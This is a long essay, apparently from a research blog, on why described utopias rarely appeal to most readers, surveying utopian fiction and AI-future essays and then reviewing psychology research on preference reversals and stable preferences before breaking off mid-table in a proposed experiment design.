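In his moderately conservative utopia, everyone has good health, control over their own body and property, and enough to live on without working. Much of life revolves around art, games and science that would be impossible today. One artwork lets a person live the first fifty years of a fictional character's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart. Shortly after the divorce, the person wanders into a bar and hears a song that fits the moment perfectly, and the simulation ends. People call the whole fifty years a song, and they call another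 work, which builds up just as elaborately to a meal, a sandwich.

People in this world still envy each other, argue about taste and fail in their careers. Karnofsky keeps these problems so that readers can find something close to their current lives. His moderately radical utopia is similar, except that meditation and related practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less jealous. That removes much suffering, but he thinks it also makes the world sound a little duller and more alien.

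Karnofsky expects some readers to want work, such as saving lives, that is more meaningful than art and games. He replies that most people don't save lives at work now, and that those who do don't seem any happier. He gives no figures, and people who save lives, such as nurses, could fairly object that they don't do the work to be happy.

In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends television programmes about people doing something optional, such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, to give a feel for the moderately conservative utopia. The bakers care a lot about whether a cake rises, but nobody goes hungry if it doesn't. The programmes' popularity shows that a story can hold an audience without violence or poverty. But they take place in the ordinary world, so viewers don't have to accept an unfamiliar society. Karnofsky adds that viewers won't want to live in the world of a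 programme if they don't like the people in it.

He also thinks people can accept large changes more easily if they happen gradually. Sexual customs have moved some way towards those of *Brave New World*, but over decades, and anyone who prefers monogamy can still practise it.

A novelist can imitate this by telling a utopia's history. *Everything for Everyone* (2022), by M. E. O'Brien and Eman Abdelhadi, consists of imaginary interviews about how a commune replaced the old order in New York. *The Low Bar* (2024), an essay on the book, notes that other recent utopias, including Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, also use many voices and invented documents such as policy reports and obituaries. Narrators who disagree make a society sound less uniform and more believable, though readers can believe in a society without wanting to live there.

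### Letting people choose among utopias

Nozick's framework utopia doesn't ask people to agree on a way of life at all. He lists thirty-six people, including Buddha, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, adds "you, and your parents", and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. His argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* runs roughly like this:

1. People differ so much that no single community would be best for everyone.
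2. Nobody can have every good thing at once, and people disagree about which ones to give up.
3. Even if one society were best for everyone, it would be too complicated for anybody to design in advance.
4. People should therefore be free to start communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike.

The last step replaces design with filtering. A town can end up with good restaurants even if nobody knows the perfect menu, because diners stop going to the bad ones. But a family that leaves a community may lose far more than a diner who wastes an evening, including its home and most of its friends.

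The communities don't have to share Nozick's free-market views. According to the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), one community could have private property and another could be a commune, and the Amish could refuse electricity as long as they held nobody captive.

A framework deals directly with disagreement about ideals. In the earlier example of four equally popular utopias, people rated their favourite 5 and the others 3, so each utopia averaged 3.5. If everyone could live in their favourite, the average would be 5.

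That assumes everyone moves alone. If the same people live in couples paired at random, three couples in four will disagree about where to live. In each of those couples, one partner gets a 5 and the other a 3, so the overall average falls to 4.25. This is still much better than 3.5, and real couples usually have more in common than randomly paired ones. But the gain shrinks further if people also want to live near their parents, children and friends.

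Children are a harder problem, because they don't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick says they must somehow learn about the alternatives but doesn't explain how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests letting adults sue their parents for failing to educate them. Damages would come too late to change their childhood, and someone who knew nothing of the outside world might never learn that they could sue.

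Scott Alexander tries to solve this in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals some unknown islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives start one community, radical free-marketeers another, and dieters a third where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work. A central government called UniGov prevents wars, limits pollution that crosses borders and stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. It also gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave their community and requires every child to take a class about the others.

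The examples make Alexander's version much easier to picture than Nozick's. A reader may hate most of the islands, but nobody has to live on them. But UniGov has much more to do than Nozick's minimal state. It must be powerful enough to rescue a frightened teenager from any island and honest enough not to abuse that power. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that the scheme relies on a magician's government to solve every problem. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that even a minimal state could protect such a framework. One of his reasons, according to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, is that its taxes might stifle communities that produce little surplus.

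A framework also can't satisfy people whose ideal has to apply to everyone. Someone who thinks every child should have an equal start in life won't be content to live on an island where that happens while children on the next island have no schools.

In Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* novels, people don't have to move to live under different laws. Adults join one of several "Hives", nations without territory, so members of different Hives can share a house. *Writing the Distant Future of Global Politics* (2018) describes the Cousins, a Hive of nearly two billion members whose volunteers act on every note in the suggestion box. The Cousins have the strictest rules about behaviour and the gentlest punishments. But Palmer also gives her world a catch, because its long peace turns out to depend on secret assassinations.

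Karnofsky combines a framework with his spectrum of worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to his two extreme worlds and the two in between. People choose a door and decide whether to remember the waiting room and return whenever they like, or forget it and return automatically after ten years. They live long enough to try each world at least twice, for sixty or seventy years each time, and anyone can design a new world and add it to the choices.

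He finds this arrangement somewhat plausible and satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone. It probably comes closer than anything else here to escaping his dilemma while still offering a radical change. Readers can picture what is behind each door, and they don't have to go through it. But the waiting room doesn't help a woman who wants the third door if her husband wants the first.

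### Utopias with faults

Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) describes Anarres, a dry, barren moon where people live without government, money or private property. Its hero, the physicist Shevek, lives through a famine and discovers that a jealous senior colleague can block his work and that neighbours' disapproval controls people almost as well as laws would. He travels to the rich capitalist planet Urras, finds it worse and goes home.

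The literary scholar Tom Moylan called books like this "critical utopias" in *Demand the Impossible* (1986). In his account, they present utopia as a dream rather than a blueprint, and their societies still have faults and can change. His other examples include Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* and Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, both from the 1970s.

A utopia's faults give its characters something to struggle against and something to hope for, so the society seems less boring and finished. They also let readers see what happens to someone who objects. In *The Dispossessed*, Shevek and his friends set up their own printing group, and an angry crowd throws stones when he leaves for Urras, but no police come for him. A reader of *Walden Two* has to guess how that community would treat a serious rebel.

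Faults do make a place less attractive. *The Dispossessed* won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the main American prizes for science fiction, but people can admire the novel without wanting to live on the dusty moon it describes. Readers can imagine the same society without the famine, because the drought that caused it has nothing to do with anarchism. But the nosy neighbours are part of the ideal itself, because people who have no police rely on each other's disapproval.

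### Trouble at the border

Karnofsky thinks the most successful utopias today are probably *Star Trek* and Banks's Culture novels. In both, most of the action takes place where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* treats *Star Trek* as an exception to the gloom of Cold War fiction and compares it to the United Nations on a galactic scale.

Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) uses this technique. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, has everything he needs and is bored. The Culture sends him to the Empire of Azad, where people compete for power by playing an enormously complicated game. The empire supplies the danger and cruelty that a plot needs, and the longer Gurgeh spends there, the better his home looks. Dickens similarly used the pawnshops to make the Cratchits' dinner look good.

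Readers learn little from this technique about ordinary life in the utopia. Someone who would love to be a starship captain might not want to be one of the billions who stay at home. When Banks shows Gurgeh at home, Gurgeh is so restless that he cheats at a game and exposes himself to blackmail.

Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, wanted the crew in *The Next Generation* to have outgrown petty quarrels, and several of the writers complained that this left them without drama. A later series, *Deep Space Nine*, was set on a space station near a planet recovering from a brutal occupation, and the station's commander remarks that it's easy to be a saint in paradise.

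The Culture appeals to people with very different politics. Banks was a socialist, but the billionaire Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after Culture starships. Each may be filling in the ordinary life that the novels leave vague, as Nozick's followers did with their movement's plans.

### Huxley tries again

In his last novel, *Island* (1962), Huxley used many of the same elements as in *Brave New World* to depict a society he admired, so the two books allow an unusually close comparison. A shipwrecked journalist, Will Farnaby, explores the island of Pala, and its people explain how they live.

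| | World State | Pala |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Soma, an escape from reality | Moksha, a mushroom people take in ceremonies to see reality more clearly |
| Home | State nurseries | The parents' home and about twenty others where the child can stay |
| Conditioning | Electric shocks make babies hate books and flowers | Food and stroking make babies fond of people and animals |
| Breeding | Technicians damage lower-caste embryos | Couples may use artificial insemination to "improve the race" |

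Pala also uses conditioning, which seemed to be the main thing that made the World State sinister. A mother strokes her baby and repeats the word "good" while she feeds it, so that the baby will come to like whatever person or animal it is touching. An islander cheerfully compares this to Pavlov's work with dogs.

The important difference is that the Palanese training takes no abilities away from the child, and a mother could explain it to her grown daughter without embarrassment. The Palanese also train their most suggestible children to resist propaganda, and a child who is unhappy at home can stay with another family.

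Huxley also writes about the two societies in different tones. The World State's officials are pompous and its nurses are alarming, whereas nearly everyone who explains Pala is wise and kind. Some of the reader's approval of Pala probably comes from this tone, but it doesn't make every practice there acceptable. Lee, in *The Yoga Of Love*, an appreciation for *Island*'s fiftieth anniversary, found the artificial insemination uncomfortable to read about, especially because Will's question about its ethics gets a brisk answer.

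Critics disagreed about the book. Kermode (1962) called it "one of the worst novels ever written". He thought disgust had given Huxley's earlier fiction its energy, and that Huxley as a novelist could do nothing with people who were nearly all happy, sane and intelligent. He added that Pala has to do without art because nobody there is unhappy enough to make any. The publisher Penguin quotes the novelist Anthony Burgess, who praised the book's brilliance and honesty, and the bookshop City Lights quotes warm reviews from several newspapers. Sellers choose the most positive lines, so these quotations show only that some reviewers liked the book.

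Huxley admitted that the explanations in *Island* outweighed the story. Lee agrees that the plot is thin and that most of the characters stand around explaining things, but finds the ideas brilliant and Pala enviable. A reader can therefore think a utopian novel is badly written and still want to live in the society it describes.

The psychologist Timothy Leary modelled a psychedelic community on Huxley's *Island*, though a colleague who visited was alarmed by how much it resembled a cult. Longreads describes Huxley's influence on Esalen, a retreat in California, as immense, but that influence came mainly from his writing on mysticism. These examples are the same kind of evidence as Bellamy's clubs, on a much smaller scale.

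Huxley also avoided showing whether Pala would last. According to NYU's summary, a neighbouring country's army invades at the end of the novel. The island falls because of outsiders' greed, so readers never see its people deal with a serious quarrel among themselves.

### Starting from the reader's best moments

Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) has almost no social detail and doesn't describe anyone's job or house. It is written as if by a possible future version of the reader, who asks the reader to remember the best moments of their life and says that existence could be far better than those moments. The letter recommends living longer, thinking better and feeling better.

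The philosopher Joe Carlsmith admires the letter in his own essay on utopia. He calls such visions "sublime", because they stress how far utopia lies beyond our understanding, and contrasts them with "concrete" ones that describe how people live. He worries that concrete utopias are too small, and illustrates this with a joke from Bostrom in which great apes debating whether to become human list plenty of bananas among the advantages. The apes are right about the bananas but miss nearly everything that matters in a human life.

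Carlsmith notes that sublime visions can become empty. People who look forward to seeing their families again in heaven may feel little excitement about eternal union with God. Bostrom's letter partly avoids this problem because it begins with the reader's own memories. Like subtraction, it takes its detail from the reader's life, so it can be vivid without invented detail.

It also assumes that going further in the same direction would keep making life better, but someone who prefers two sugars in their tea to one won't necessarily enjoy twenty. Carlsmith replies that the human brain is small and specific, and nowhere near the physical limits of what minds could be. He concedes that people might not value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now.

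Many of life's best moments also depend on what comes before and after them. A couple's joy at the birth of their child has a lot to do with the months before and the years they expect afterwards, so it would make little sense to feel it continuously. A reader could also accept everything in Bostrom's letter and still not know who governs the utopia it describes.

### Futures with AI

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes mostly about the problems AI could remove and much less about how people would spend their days. He thinks powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. It could eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for much less mental illness and poverty. He avoids a science-fiction tone because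 he thinks talk of things like uploaded minds makes people take the claims less seriously.

In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted enormous advances but wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Like Karnofsky's conservative approach, this reassures readers by telling them what they can keep.

Some critics objected to how Amodei hoped to reach the future he described, rather than to the future itself. The physicist Max Tegmark replied within days in "The Hopium Wars". He objected to Amodei's hope that a group of democracies would gain a decisive lead in AI, because he thought nobody knew how to control the systems they would be racing to build. Someone who wants every cure on Amodei's list could make the same objection.

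Other critics dislike the imagined future itself. In *Messy Utopias*, Chandler and Veeraraghavan criticize the old picture of robots, flying cars and frictionless cities. They find it hard to imagine who would be attracted to such a world of automated convenience, and point out that somebody still has to build and maintain the machines. Their objection applies much less to a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

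In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He avoids describing a final destination, and compares his approach to that of a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep the options open. A viatopia might have material abundance, advanced science, very little risk of catastrophe and good ways of settling disagreements.

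Amodei has reason to be so cautious. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that eutopia is a narrow target and that even a future of abundance could be a moral catastrophe. If they are right, a society could have everything on Amodei's list and still have gone badly wrong in some other way.

One reader asked what supporters of viatopia would do differently from people who fix the most urgent problems one by one, since both want wealth and safety. MacAskill's partial answer is that someone who thinks only about urgent problems may want to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, while someone aiming for viatopia might accept a delay in exchange for more wisdom and security. The same reader suggested that well-regulated markets could serve as a viatopia, and another replied that an efficient market can still leave billions of people poor. They disagreed once somebody filled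 in a detail, as Karnofsky's dilemma would predict.

### Do the techniques work on more than a few readers?

Most of the evidence for these techniques comes from individual readers, such as Lee on Pala or Karnofsky on his own waiting room. Sales, prizes and television audiences reflect far more people, but they mainly measure whether people enjoy a story. Karnofsky's poll is better evidence for subtraction, and it somewhat supports abstract descriptions of freedom. The Green and Sci-Fi utopias that Fernando's team tested had different effects even on people who liked them, so the content of a utopia matters. But the two descriptions differed in too many ways for us to learn much about technique from comparing them.

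A fairer test would keep the society the same and change only the description. Researchers could describe Pala to one group by listing the evils its people have abolished, to another as one of many islands that anyone may leave, and to a third through a resident trying to reform it. They would need to ask all the readers both whether they enjoyed the description and whether they would want to live there.

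If Robin Hanson is right about why utopias fail, better writing would do little to make them appealing. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Hanson argues that people praise peace and prosperity because it makes them look good, but that their allegiance to utopia is "paper thin". He thinks they really crave conflict in which they might rise above others.

If Hanson is right, readers should prefer utopias where they can still compete, and several of the more successful ones offer this. Karnofsky's artists want bigger audiences than their rivals, the bakers want to win, and Gurgeh plays for the highest stakes he can find. They can all compete without anyone going hungry. But competition attracts readers partly because they imagine winning, and most of them wouldn't. If a hundred people want to live in *Star Trek* because each imagines being captain of the same ship, at most one of them could have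 the life they imagine.

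## Does the failure show that people have no stable preferences over ideal worlds?

People who would love to be captain in *Star Trek* may have no opinion of the society that built the ship. Similarly, readers who recoil from *Walden Two* may have firm views about hunger, rent and noisy neighbours but none about whole societies.

A lack of stable preferences over ideal worlds is one possible explanation for why no described utopia has appealed to nearly everyone, but it isn't the only one. If it is correct, it is bad news for writers, because readers would have no settled preference for a better description to satisfy.

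### Four explanations

1. Omission: people have stable preferences, but descriptions leave out things that matter to them.
2. Disagreement: people have stable preferences, but they want different worlds.
3. Incompleteness: people rank some worlds but have no ranking of others.
4. Construction: people form a preference while answering, so the way someone puts the question helps to shape it.

Suppose a reader rates a summary of *Walden Two* 3 out of 5. If the explanation is that the summary omitted details she cares about, such as whether she could keep her dog or leave after a bad winter, her rating will change as she learns them and stop changing once she knows them all.

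If disagreement explains the failure, Clara will rate the utopia 3 however fully it is described, and her brother will just as consistently rate it 5. Only the average will look disappointing.

People's preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete. But Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes the psychologist David Krantz's suggestion that people may have only a partial ordering, because they have many goals and no common measure for them. Clara might rank *Walden Two* far above a prison but be unable to compare it with her life in Leeds.

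Being unable to compare two worlds differs from being indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one can reveal the difference. If Clara were exactly indifferent between Leeds and *Walden Two*, adding a week's holiday to life in *Walden Two* would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she probably has no ranking of the two. She may have answered 3 only because the survey had no box for "I can't compare them".

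Slovic quotes a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to explain the construction hypothesis. Of three baseball umpires, one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this hypothesis, Clara had no view of *Walden Two* until somebody asked, and she might have given it 4 if the summary had opened with the four-hour working day.

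*Values and preferences*, a review of the research, argues that all preferences are constructed if "constructed" means only that they depend on context. Someone who wants soup in January and ice cream in July isn't confused. Construction counts against stable preferences over ideal worlds only if a reader's view of a world changes when only the question has changed.

Several of these explanations could also apply to the same person. Clara might have a settled view about hunger, no view about raising children communally, and a wrong guess about the dog.

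### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets such as this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

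The two bets had almost the same average payoff, $3.95 per play for the safe bet and $3.94 for the risky one. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

Anyone who prefers the safe bet to the risky one should ask a higher price to sell it. But 127 of the 173 students asked a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

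Carelessness can't explain this. Careless students should also have made the opposite mistake, choosing the risky bet but asking a higher price for the safe one, and 83 percent never did. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random errors alone could not produce such a lopsided pattern.

They think people use a different method for each task. Someone naming a price starts from the $16 they could win and lowers it for the odds, but not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the chance of winning.

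In a later experiment, students played for real money. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a 31 percent chance of 1,600. When he priced the bets, he asked for 400 points each time for the safe one, but 500, 650 and then 550 for the risky one.

Such preferences could lose him a lot of points. Suppose he buys the risky bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 400. He now has no bet and 150 fewer points, and an opponent could repeat this until he had no points left. Of eleven students whom the researchers interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about a scheme like this, and two never changed any.

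This student was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the same question and contradicted himself only when they changed it. So if Clara rated *Walden Two* 3 on two occasions, that wouldn't be enough to show she had a stable preference.

Slovic describes how the finding held up in later experiments. He and Lichtenstein repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 87 percent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the result but confirmed it. Other researchers did eventually eliminate reversals, in markets where people had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Readers of utopias have none of these.

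### From bets to whole societies

Slovic thinks people construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one about a job, a home or surgery. A choice between societies involves all of those at once.

He also describes an experiment closer to the question of utopia, in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 percent of them did both. This is probably because choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Similarly, someone might choose the more equal of two utopias because that choice is easy to defend, but demand more money to give up a place in the richer one.

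However, Lichtenstein and Slovic made the bets in each pair nearly equal in value. If one bet had been worth a hundred times as much as the other, hardly any student would have reversed. Their results therefore cast much more doubt on close preferences, such as for the winner of Karnofsky's poll over the runner-up, than on a preference for a town without cholera over the same town with it.

How people are asked also affects whether their preferences look consistent. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, inferred how much people valued a bet from their repeated choices between the bet and different sums of money. Preference reversals largely disappeared with this method, but were as strong as ever when the same people had to state a value directly.

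People's choices were roughly consistent with each other, even though they didn't match the prices people named. Most people wavered a little when they faced the same choice again. Someone can waver slightly and still have a preference, just as a bathroom scale that varies by a pound can still show that an adult is heavier than a child. This suggests that researchers studying utopias should ask people to choose between worlds many times rather than rely on a rating out of 5.

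Preferences can also settle with practice. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used annoying noises because they wanted a subject on which nobody had prior tastes. Their 84 students earned points for listening to sounds that resembled an emergency alert and varied in loudness and length. Preferences settled fastest among students who had to make hard choices, such as between a loud sound that earned many points and a quieter one that earned fewer. Reading descriptions of the sounds was a poor substitute for hearing them.

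Readers of utopias are like the students who only read descriptions. They might develop stable preferences if they could spend a month in each world, as Karnofsky's waiting room would allow. On this view, a reader who has no preference between two utopias today could still form one.

### Questions about living longer

Surveys about longer life seem at first to show clearly that people change their minds when the wording changes. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent didn't want them, according to Medical Xpress (2013), and 51 percent thought they would be bad for society.

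Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great desire for extended life and health amongst the American public*, got a very different result by promising good health. They asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When told they would stay young in mind and body, 42 percent chose to live indefinitely and only 20 percent chose 85. In an earlier survey without that promise, fewer than 1 percent wanted an unlimited life.

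Donner and colleagues also asked about staying young only in mind or only in body, and those answers resembled the ones in the earlier surveys. This comparison is the most useful because the rest of the question stayed the same.

These results are better evidence that the descriptions left out important details than that people construct their preferences when asked. Someone with stable preferences could want 120 healthy years but refuse 80 healthy years followed by 40 frail ones. People who were told only about a longer life probably assumed they would become frail, as they had seen their grandparents do.

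A newer survey fits the same explanation. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* reports that 61 percent of Americans would pause their biological age if they could, and 64 percent would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. Someone who wants healthy years but doesn't much want frail ones could give both answers and also turn down Pew's treatments.

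Economists and the public also gave very different answers in the surveys that Bet On It's *Life Extension* compares. A large majority of the economists thought that life-extending treatments would be good for society. Economists may know something other people don't, or care less about crowding.

To test whether people construct their preferences when asked, researchers would have to change the wording while keeping the facts the same. For example, they could offer one group "a healthy life of 120 years" and another "a healthy life that ends after 120 years". These surveys include no such comparison.

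The closest thing to a test of whether the answer format matters is a comparison of two surveys on how long people would want to live if guaranteed youth. Donner and colleagues offered four options, and 42 percent of respondents chose an unlimited life. Hornsey and colleagues left the answer open, and 29.3 percent did. A short list that included "indefinitely" may have made that answer more tempting. But Hornsey's participants came from nine places around the world, so the gap may just reflect who answered.

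### Hanson's near and far minds

In *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains his remark about people's "paper thin" allegiance to utopia. He thinks that in "far" mode people consider a question abstractly and give answers that make them look good to others, while in "near" mode they make concrete private choices and are more in touch with what they want.

When people are asked about an ideal world in general, they think abstractly, in far mode, and praise peace, justice and prosperity. When they read a vivid, detailed description of such a world, they think concretely, in near mode, and look for opportunities to rise above others. They find none and recoil, then give the first respectable reason that comes to mind, such as a lack of freedom.

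This fits Karnofsky's poll, in which single features did better than complete worlds, and his own reaction to the summary of *Walden Two*.

Hanson thinks people do have a stable preference, for winning, and that only their praise of utopia changes with the question they are asked. His theory therefore isn't quite a theory of constructed preferences. If he is right, no peaceful society could satisfy that preference for everyone.

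Hanson's main evidence that people care about rank is a study of 87,000 people in Britain. Their income rank predicted their life satisfaction, but their income did not once the researchers accounted for rank. One of Hanson's readers replied that the effect is small. Moving from 40th to 20th among 200 people raised satisfaction by only about 1.8 percent, so other motives could still matter a great deal.

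Migration also fits Hanson's view poorly. Many people move to a richer or safer country even though they will start near the bottom, and an engineer may drive a taxi there for years. Some compare themselves with the neighbours they left behind, and Hanson could count doing better than those neighbours as a kind of winning. But many seem to move for the safety and the schools.

The psychology behind near and far modes is also in doubt. It comes from construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, are unlikely, or concern strangers. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested this on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026). For distance in time, the effect fell from a large 0.92 standard deviations in the original experiment to 0.08 in the new one. For distance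 in space, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Supporters of the theory dispute this. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary, attributes the new study's results to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect.

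Hanson's argument doesn't need much of the theory. It requires that abstract descriptions bring out people's ideals and concrete ones bring out their self-interest, which could be true even if distance has little to do with it. But then he needs separate evidence for that claim, and the poll doesn't provide it, because a detailed description also contains more things that a sincere reader could dislike.

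A researcher could tell some readers that they would be in the top tenth of a utopia by status and others that they would be in the bottom tenth. If Hanson is right, readers at the top should keep liking the utopia as the description gets more detailed, while those at the bottom should come to like it less. But readers might prefer to be at the top of any society, so the researcher would have to run the same test with an ordinary country and see whether status matters more in utopia.

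### How stable preferences can produce low scores

Even if people had perfectly stable preferences, they could easily give whole utopias mediocre scores. These illustrations use invented numbers, and each shows a different way this could happen.

In Illustration 1, a reader cares about six features of a world: health, freedom, friendship, purpose, beauty and fairness. By her standards, a utopia scores 0.9 out of 1 on each. If she averages the scores, she values the utopia at 0.9. If she multiplies them, she values it at 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

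On a scale from 1 (a worthless world) to 5 (a perfect one), those values would become 4.6 and 3.1. So the same reader could rate every feature highly but the whole world only slightly above the middle.

She might still want to live there, since a middling rating out of 5 doesn't mean that someone prefers the present. If our world achieves 0.7 on each feature, it is worth only about 0.12 to her, and the utopia is more than four times as good.

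As a second illustration, suppose a suspicious reader would rate a world 5 if it is as pleasant as it sounds and 1 if its rulers are secretly coercing everyone. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance of coercion, his expected rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8.

The reader's expected rating is just below 4, like those of the best utopias in Karnofsky's poll, but his preferences are very firm. He loves the world as described and would hate the coercive version. Better evidence about its government would raise his expected rating, to 4.8 if he came to think the chance of coercion was only 5 percent. A bare assurance that nobody is forcing anyone to smile might lower it.

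In the third illustration, half the readers give a world 5 and half give it 2, and all of them would give the same score next year. The average is 3.5, which none of them gave.

### When one missing thing spoils a world

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to explain why a very good future may be hard to reach. In their simplest model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future halves with each factor added and is 1/2ⁿ with *n* factors.

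One low factor is enough to make a future's value low, so with five factors the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them is worth about 0.48.

They compare this to the life of somebody who has money, good friends and a job they love, but also has chronic pain. That one problem can make the whole life much worse.

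Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a future with a hidden flaw begins with what they call a common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they want, without war or environmental damage. They argue that such a world could still have lost most of its possible value. It might, for instance, treat conscious digital beings as property or be far smaller than it could have been. Its people might never notice, because they would have everything they wanted for themselves.

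The model is about how good a future is, whereas Karnofsky's poll measured how much readers liked a description. Readers might also judge worlds by multiplying their features, but that is a separate claim about psychology. It is plausible for some features, since most people would find wealth nearly worthless in a world without freedom. But bad music wouldn't ruin a utopia for most people, so readers probably multiply some features and add others.

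The model also multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so no future can have a negative value. But a world full of torture would be worse than an empty one, and the model can't represent that.

Yudkowsky made a more extreme argument in "Value is Fragile" (2009), about a future shaped by minds that had all human values but one. His main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind without it might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

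In another of his examples, a mind values the feeling of making a discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything, so it simply gives itself the feeling. In another, a mind makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He thinks that in each case, losing a single value would remove nearly everything worth having.

In the product model, one factor has fallen almost to zero, so the others hardly matter. One reader of the essay instead compared human values to a tower standing on four large beams. Removing one would be a disaster, but only because each beam carries so much weight. A tower on twenty-five smaller beams could lose one safely. Which comparison is better depends on how many things people care about deeply and whether one can make up for another.

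If Yudkowsky is right, a reader could reject a utopia with many good features because it lacks one value, and still be consistent. Voltaire's lovers have pleasure, company and good food, and lack only variety. But Yudkowsky was writing about the total loss of a value, and described utopias rarely lack one entirely. People in *Walden Two*, for example, can take up the violin when they get bored. Yudkowsky's argument shows that preferences can be stable and very demanding, but it doesn't explain a score of 3 for a world with nothing essential missing.

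Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a near-perfect future to a mirage that recedes as people approach it, which counts against stable preferences. People think life would be nearly ideal if they had just one more thing, then get it and find that a lot is still missing. If utopia works the same way, somebody might rate it 5 from outside and 3 after moving in, even though it hadn't changed.

That person could still prefer utopia to their old life on both occasions. In that case, they would have raised their standard for a 5, as people in a better house may do when they rate their lives. A change in ratings matters less than a change in which world someone would choose.

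### What the illustrations leave open

The illustrations show that mediocre scores are compatible with stable preferences. But someone who makes up an answer on the spot can produce the same score, so the illustrations can't show that people have stable preferences.

Suppose a hundred people rate a utopia twice, several months apart. Both times, fifty give it 5 and fifty give it 2, so the average is 3.5. This could happen in two very different ways:

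- The same fifty people like it both times, and nobody changes their mind.
- Everyone effectively tosses a coin each time, so about half of them give a different answer the second time.

The averages and the spread of scores are identical, so only a record of each person's answers would show the difference. Karnofsky's two essays don't include one.

Another weakness is that the numbers are invented. Assuming a 30 percent chance of coercion gives an expected rating of 3.8, but assuming 60 percent gives 2.6. Someone can match almost any score by choosing a suitable probability, so a match isn't evidence that readers suspected coercion. Researchers would have to ask readers how likely they thought it was.

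Suspicion can also make a stable preference look unstable. Suppose one summary calls the people of a utopia "residents" and another calls them "inmates". The second word might raise a reader's estimate of the chance of coercion from 30 to 60 percent and lower his rating from 3.8 to 2.6. He still feels the same about coercive and pleasant societies, but he now thinks this one is more likely to be coercive.

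It would also be a mistake to treat consistent ratings as proof of a stable preference. A reader who gives every version of a utopia the same low rating might have one, or might just dislike the word "utopia" and ignore the rest of the description.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A good experiment would begin with a complete invented world that no reader has met in a novel. Before anyone rated it, researchers would write down several hundred facts about it, from how courts work to what people do on a rainy Sunday. If they added details later, they could change the world itself, and a different rating would not show that readers' preferences were unstable.

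The same people would then go through four tests:

1. They rate a description, and rate it again three months later in identical words.
2. They rate a version with the same facts in different words.
3. They learn more facts in stages, and rate the world after each stage.
4. They choose between this world and several others, some of which the researchers improve slightly.

The hypotheses predict different results for an individual reader.

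| Explanation | Same words again | Same facts in new words | More facts | Slight improvement to one of two closely matched worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
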